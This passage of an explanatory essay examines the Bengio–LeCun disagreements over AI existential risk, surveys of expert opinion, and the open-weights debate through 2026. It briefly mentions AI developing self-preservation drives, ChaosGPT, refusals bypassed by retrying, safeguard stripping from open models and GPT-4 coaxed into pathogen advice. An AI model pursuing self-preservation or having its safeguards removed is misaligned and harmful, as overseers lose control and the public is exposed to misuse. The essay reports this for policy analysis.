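Byrnes also complained that everyone kept changing the subject to when dangerous AI would arrive and whether language models would lead to it, though the resolution mentioned neither. He wrote that if astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit Earth in 2123, nobody would object to calling it an existential threat. He thought Bengio came close to conceding that the danger had to be less than twenty years away to matter. Bengio had been clearer before the debate, when he told Griffiths that people needed to start work whether superhuman AI was three years away or thirty.

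The speakers also strayed into policy. People can believe a problem is serious without supporting a particular law. Byrnes, for example, considered AI a very large existential risk but weakly opposed a ban on large training runs. He also thought both sides made arguments that worked partly through mood and association. LeCun's list of failed predictions about past technologies and Bengio's comparison of AI companies with fossil fuel companies may both have worked this way. LeCun's list made worry look foolish without showing that AI resembled those technologies.

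The last item on Byrnes's list was Mitchell's claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as disinformation and bias. Byrnes replied that by this logic climate change distracts from obesity, and that the argument assumes the motion is false. If AI had a greater than 10% chance of causing extinction within fifty years, as he believed, it would deserve attention even if other problems received less. Mitchell was right that attention is limited, but how much of it extinction deserves depends on how likely it is, which was the question the speakers were debating.

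### Two studies of why experts disagree

Later research suggests that most of the disagreement would remain even if these confusions were cleared up. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published machine learning papers, and 111 responded. Participants rated nine statements about AI risk and said how well they knew certain technical terms. Their answers formed two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that people could always turn it off, while others expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

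Field found that people who knew less about AI safety tended to worry less. Only 21% of respondents had a good or fairly good knowledge of "instrumental convergence", the technical name for Bengio's point about subgoals. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI more capable than people), 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

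Ignorance of the standard safety arguments may not explain the disagreement in the Munk Debate. Von Wendt thought neither LeCun nor Mitchell seemed very familiar with them, but Byrnes, who had discussed them with Mitchell, said she knew them and rejected them. The correlations in Field's survey are also modest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation. People who already worry about AI may simply read more about safety. The sample was small, with a response rate of about 10%, and most of its few safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

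The two clusters also fit the debaters imperfectly. Mitchell belongs with those who see AI as a tool. LeCun shares that group's confidence that people can control AI, but he wants to build machines with objectives and drives and expects them to surpass people.

Field also gave each participant one of four short articles to read. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a news story that did not mention existential risk. Participants' opinions barely changed, and Field could not show that any article had a significant effect. The Toronto audience had likewise said it was open to persuasion and then shifted very little overall.

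In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) examined the arguments themselves, using several language models to break down arguments about AI from 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's interview podcast. They first posted the study in December 2025, and the figures here are from their September 2026 revision. The models identified 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral, and sorted the premises behind them into five types. The researchers then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for "root" disagreements, those that would remain even if the pair settled all their others.

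The examples in this table come from the Munk Debate and are only illustrations. Each definitional percentage is 100 minus the sum of the percentages for the other four types.

| Type of premise | Example | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Almost any goal gives a machine a reason to preserve itself | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | Human-level AI will arrive within 20 years | 10.7% | 25.7% |
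| Factual | A researcher helped GPT-4 during the CAPTCHA test | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | Human extinction would be unacceptable | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional | A threat exists even if future work will remove it | 5.5% | 4.1% |

About two thirds of the root disagreements were over causal claims and forecasts. Very few were over definitions, although several of Byrnes's complaints were about what the question meant. The method may partly explain this, because it counts a disagreement only when two people make incompatible claims about the same thing, and people who talk past each other often don't. The podcast guests were also mostly interviewed separately, so they had less opportunity to change the subject on an opponent. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, which supports the accuracy of the extraction but doesn't show whether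 the guests represent experts in general.

Byrnes's account is consistent with these results. He thought the biggest reason he disagreed with LeCun was a technical question, whether LeCun's design would work.

Koçak and colleagues also compared LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligent AI. Both regarded extinction as unacceptable, but they disagreed about whether AI would improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether good AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable. Bengio is less pessimistic than Yampolskiy, but he and Tegmark had pressed LeCun on much the same points at the Toronto debate.

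## Should powerful models have open weights, and what should the law restrict?

The motion in Toronto was only about whether AI posed an existential threat. Four months later, Bengio and LeCun argued in the comments under one of LeCun's Facebook posts about whether anyone should be able to download a powerful model.

### The October exchange

In a post, LeCun called on the "silent majority" of AI scientists and engineers to speak up. He thought they believed in AI's power and reliability. The Peak described the post as an appeal to experts who did not believe that AI threatened humanity with extinction, and VentureBeat reported that it drew more than 150 comments. Bengio replied that nobody yet understood how to design safe, powerful AI, and that safety and governance needed major investment. He also compared openly releasing powerful systems to handing out dangerous weapons.

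LeCun answered that people should design AI to be safe instead of imagining catastrophes, and that a lot of money was already going into safe design. He rejected the weapons comparison, arguing that the purpose of AI is to enhance human intelligence, not to cause harm. Jason Eisner, a professor at Johns Hopkins and a research director at Microsoft, defended the comparison. Bengio agreed with Eisner and added that restricting access could minimise the harm, though not remove the risk.

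LeCun's point about purpose is a weak reply to a concern about misuse, because the people who build a tool don't decide how everyone else uses it. In July, Bengio had given senators the example of an AI trained on molecular biology data, which can help design a medicine or a chemical weapon. But the comparison with missiles also leaves out the benefits of a model that translates or writes code, which millions of people could put to good use, when few could do so with a missile.

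### The charge of regulatory capture

The argument became more personal at the end of the month. LeCun told Hinton on X that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" those who wanted to protect their business by banning open research and open models, as reported in Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023). In another post, copied on the forum page *Regulate Us!*, LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" and predicted that a few companies would control AI if the fear-mongering worked.

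Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, accused large technology companies of spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with open source. Hinton replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat. According to VentureBeat, LeCun, by contrast, thought some of the companies' leaders were sincerely worried but had an "unwarranted superiority complex" that led them to think they could be trusted with the technology and the public could not.

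Bengio answered on 2 November in Business Insider's *The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI* (2023). LeCun had claimed that AI would not wipe out humanity, and Bengio said of him, "he doesn't know — nobody knows". Bengio also called concentration of power the "number two problem" after existential risk, and said governments should listen to independent voices when they write rules.

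Bengio's independence does not fully answer LeCun, who had accused him of helping the companies by accident. Licences and audits cost a small firm proportionally more than a large one, so even well-meant rules could protect the leading companies. Bengio had seen this problem, and in his July testimony he proposed that a substantial fraction of licensed organisations be bound to spread the benefits, through public funding or a duty to serve the global public good. In his FAQ, he also wanted international organisations to develop the most powerful systems, which would take away the leading companies' most valuable work. LeCun's fear would be more realistic if legislators adopted the licences without these other measures.

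### LeCun's case for open models

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, free for research and most commercial use, while OpenAI charged for GPT-4. LeCun welcomed the release. He had earlier seen Meta hold back its technology for fear of lawsuits and public criticism, according to Fast Company's *Why Meta’s Yann LeCun isn’t buying the AI doomer narrative*.

LeCun's main argument was that a few Silicon Valley engineers shouldn't control AI assistants, which he expected to replace search engines and social networks as people's main way into the digital world. He hoped that people everywhere would contribute to open AI platforms, as they do to Wikipedia, so that the systems would reflect the full range of human knowledge and culture. Otherwise, he warned, a handful of American and Chinese companies would control them, which would harm democracy and cultural diversity. "This is what keeps me up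 at night," he wrote, according to The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*.

Open weights only partly solve this problem. A community can adapt a downloaded model to its own language, and the developer cannot later take it away. But Meta kept Llama 2's training data private, and few organisations can afford to train a leading model from scratch, so everyone else still depends on a company deciding to publish the next one.

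LeCun also argued that openness speeds up research and makes AI safer. He reminded senators that the internet runs on open-source software such as Linux, and said that open models let more people find and fix vulnerabilities. Businesses and researchers could also build on models they could not afford to make. In early November, a group of researchers and industry figures, including the investor Martin Casado, wrote to President Biden with similar concerns about innovation (McNamara, 2023, *Open Source AI*). Biden had just signed an executive order on AI, and the NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, later consulted the public about open weights.

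The comparison with Linux works well for accidental flaws, because users who learn of a flaw want it fixed. It works less well for misuse, because someone who wants a model to help write malware has no reason to install an update that prevents that.

LeCun accepted that giving Llama 2 away carried a risk of abuse. He compared better AI to a faster car that is safer in many ways because it has brakes, seatbelts and airbags. But anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove its safeguards.

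Meta also had commercial reasons to publish Llama. The Decoder suggested that Meta might want Llama to become a kind of operating system for AI applications, like Google's Android for phones, and earn money from services built around it. When Llama 2 came out, Meta (2023) published a statement of support whose signatories included the heads of Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, and Scale AI, which supplied data to AI developers. Both stood to gain from a larger AI industry. But The Decoder also thought LeCun himself may have started Meta's open-source strategy.

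### Bengio's case for restricting the most powerful ones

In his FAQ, Bengio wrote that most AI systems are beneficial and that scientists should keep sharing results and code wherever this does not endanger the public. He thought specialised systems were much safer than general-purpose ones because they lack a broad understanding of people and society. He proposed restrictions on large, general-purpose systems that someone could turn into weapons. Their developers would keep the code and weights private, along with some of the engineering tricks needed to make the systems work.

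Bengio's reasoning began with how easily people can obtain software. Building a nuclear bomb takes rare material and equipment, but anyone can download a program, and chatbots let people instruct an AI without knowing how to code. Most people would never ask an AI to do something terrible, but a few who did would be enough to cause harm. As a joke, somebody had already made ChaosGPT, a program told to destroy humanity. It was harmless because the AI was not competent enough, but Bengio asked what would happen in five or ten years.

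Publishing a model's weights also cannot be undone. When a company finds a dangerous flaw in a model it hosts, it can change the model for every user. Websites can delete a published model, which deters casual misuse, but anyone who kept a copy can still run or share it (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

However, keeping weights private does not prevent misuse. In his testimony, Bengio cited non-experts who had coaxed GPT-4, a closed model, into giving advice on designing pandemic-grade pathogens. In August 2026, Semafor cited a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria were planning attacks with AI, mostly with closed models. The advantage of a closed model is that its developer can watch for such use and block it, but only if the developer notices it.

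Bengio partly agreed with the argument LeCun made in Toronto that good people with AI would outmatch bad people with AI. He wrote that a large and diverse set of safe AIs could help counter a rogue one, and that AI could help detect pathogens, cyberattacks and fraud. But like Byrnes, he thought people first had to learn how to make powerful AI safe. He wanted to limit access to superhuman systems only if they were not demonstrably safe.

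Having more good users than bad ones also helps less where attacking is easier than defending. A hacker needs to find only one weakness, while a hospital with the same model may still need weeks to repair its systems. Bengio gave the related example of existing cyber defences, which are meant for attacks that use a single piece of code, not for an AI launching many different attacks at once.

Bengio conceded that secrecy would slow the development of good AI, but argued that rogue organisations would also have to work in secret, probably with less money and fewer top scientists. This argument is more convincing for terrorist groups than for governments, which can fund the work and hire top scientists. For governments, he relied on treaties and on other states to detect and punish secret projects.

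### Does a thousandfold cut in access cut the risk a thousandfold?

After giving his formula for the risk of catastrophe, Bengio added that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall probability "by almost as much".

A simple model shows when this is true. Suppose N people or organisations have access to a dangerous system, and each independently has a probability q of causing a disaster with it. The chance that one of them does not is 1 − q, and the chance that none of them does is (1 − q) multiplied by itself N times. The risk of at least one disaster is therefore:

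risk = 1 − (1 − q)^N

The values of q in this table are illustrative.

| Chance that each actor causes disaster (q) | Risk with 1,000,000 actors | Risk with 1,000 actors | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 0.0001% | about 1,000 times |
| 1 in a million | 63% | 0.1% | about 630 times |
| 1 in a thousand | nearly 100% | 63% | about 1.6 times |

Bengio's claim is accurate when each actor has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. It fails when each actor is quite likely to cause one, because a thousand such actors are still too many. In that case, a licence would help only if it also made each holder much safer, and Bengio did want licence holders to be trained, trustworthy and closely supervised.

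In the model's terms, LeCun's argument is that q falls as N rises, because wider access strengthens defences. But if access grows from a thousand actors to a million, q has to fall about a thousandfold to keep the risk the same. Neither LeCun nor Bengio showed whether defences would improve that much, and the model leaves out the benefits of access.

Its assumptions also favor simply limiting the number of people with access. Some actors are more dangerous than others, and a criminal group or hostile government may steal a model that a harmless student can no longer download. Millions of people used ChatGPT although its weights were private, so keeping weights private does not cut access a thousandfold. It reduces the risk mainly by making each user less able to do harm.

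### What each man wanted the law to do

In his Senate testimony, Bengio named four factors that governments could influence and proposed measures for each.

| Factor | What it covers | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Who can use or modify powerful systems, and under what oversight | Licences to obtain the code or weights of advanced models |
| Misalignment | Whether a system acts as people intend | Independent audits, and a ban on powerful systems that are not convincingly safe |
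| Raw intellectual power | Algorithms, computing power and data | Registration of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power |
| Scope of actions | How much harm a system can do in the world | Limits on its use of the internet and specialised tools |

Open weights make other factors harder to control besides the first, because someone who runs a model on a private computer can retrain it toward a different goal and connect it to any tool.

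Bengio wanted criminal penalties for developing or deploying systems with dangerous capabilities, and an international treaty supported by a UN agency. He also proposed a network of secure, preferably nonprofit laboratories in several countries, under multilateral oversight. They would develop defences against rogue AI and people who misuse AI. He preferred a network to one central laboratory because it would be more robust and could pursue different ideas. General safety research would remain open, but some of the defences would be classified.

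LeCun proposed much lighter regulation. NYU's *Testimony at the U.S. Senate* summarised his appearance as a defence of the "rapid and free exchange" of ideas, code and trained models. He told senators that governments should agree on transparency requirements and on standards for red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. On X, he supported regulating products but said that regulating research implied that researchers were incompetent, reckless, self-destructive or evil.

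Product rules work best against companies that sell something, and would do little about a person who downloads a model and uses it at home to plan an attack. Bengio's scheme covers that person but needs far more international agreement, because one country that publishes its models can undo other countries' restrictions.

Their stated positions on open weights overlapped, since neither wanted every model open or every model closed. They disagreed about where the limit should be, and neither gave a usable one. LeCun did not tell the senators which models to keep closed, and Bengio referred in his testimony only to "a critical threshold of competency".

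### Open weights in 2026

Open models have since become much more powerful. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones. In July, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute put the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Its testers gave the models 70 narrow tasks and had them attack simulated computer networks. The leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were both Chinese. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but the testers succeeded by trying again.

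This gap complicates both men's arguments. Defenders with access to the best closed models get a few months to find and repair weaknesses before comparable open models appear. They would lose that time if every developer published its weights immediately. But a few months is not long, and American restrictions alone would not extend the gap, because the best open models come from China.

By the autumn there was also evidence of harm. Attackers breached several of South Korea's largest banks within days, reportedly with an open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). The committee, which published its report jointly with the House select committee on China, also says users can strip the safeguards from a newer open model for a few thousand dollars of computing. The bank attacks are the kind of misuse Bengio predicted, though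 they fell far short of a catastrophe. The attackers might also have succeeded with a closed model.

Bengio and colleagues discuss judging each release by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that from existing models and other technologies. This favours LeCun's side when an equally capable model is already public, because another adds little risk. But they warn that small additions can accumulate. If each of 20 releases added an independent 1% chance of catastrophe, each might look acceptable, but the combined risk would be about 18%.

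They say developers should test models for danger before publishing the weights, including by trying to remove the safeguards, but they do not recommend a particular law. They also describe leaving dangerous material out of the training data as a possible compromise. This can be ten times more effective against harmful retraining than defences added later, although the model may also lose some useful abilities.

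American companies have come to rely on Chinese open models. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen to help handle about 80,000 daily exchanges with guests and hosts, and DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Neither company pays the models' developers. LeCun told senators in 2023 that open-sourcing would help keep America ahead and ensure that the most important models shared American values. Three years later, the House committees found that the United States had no competitive open alternative at the price and performance companies wanted.

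LeCun could reply that this happened because American companies kept their best models closed. The committees' Republican chairmen partly agree. They want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*), but they also want American developers to build more models that companies can download. More downloadable American models would reduce dependence on China but wouldn't solve Bengio's problem, because the safeguards on an American model with the same hacking skills would be just as removable. The committees also say that Chinese developers copied the abilities of closed American models by using fake accounts to collect the models' answers, which suggests that keeping weights private protects a model only partly.

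Meta now releases the weights of some models but not others. In August 2026 it released the weights of Muse Glimmer, which is small enough to run on a personal computer, but gave developers a different form of access to the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 (Chan, 2026, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*). In an accompanying essay, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, warned against letting a few companies or governments control superintelligence. He also called for lower barriers to open-source AI in the United States, and Meta said it would publish more models soon (Reuters, 2026, *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*).

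Zuckerberg's argument about power applies more strongly to Meta's best models than to one that fits on a laptop. Yet *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it would publish the weights. The choice has legal consequences in Europe, where the EU's AI Act excuses developers of open-source models from some of its duties unless the models are powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk".
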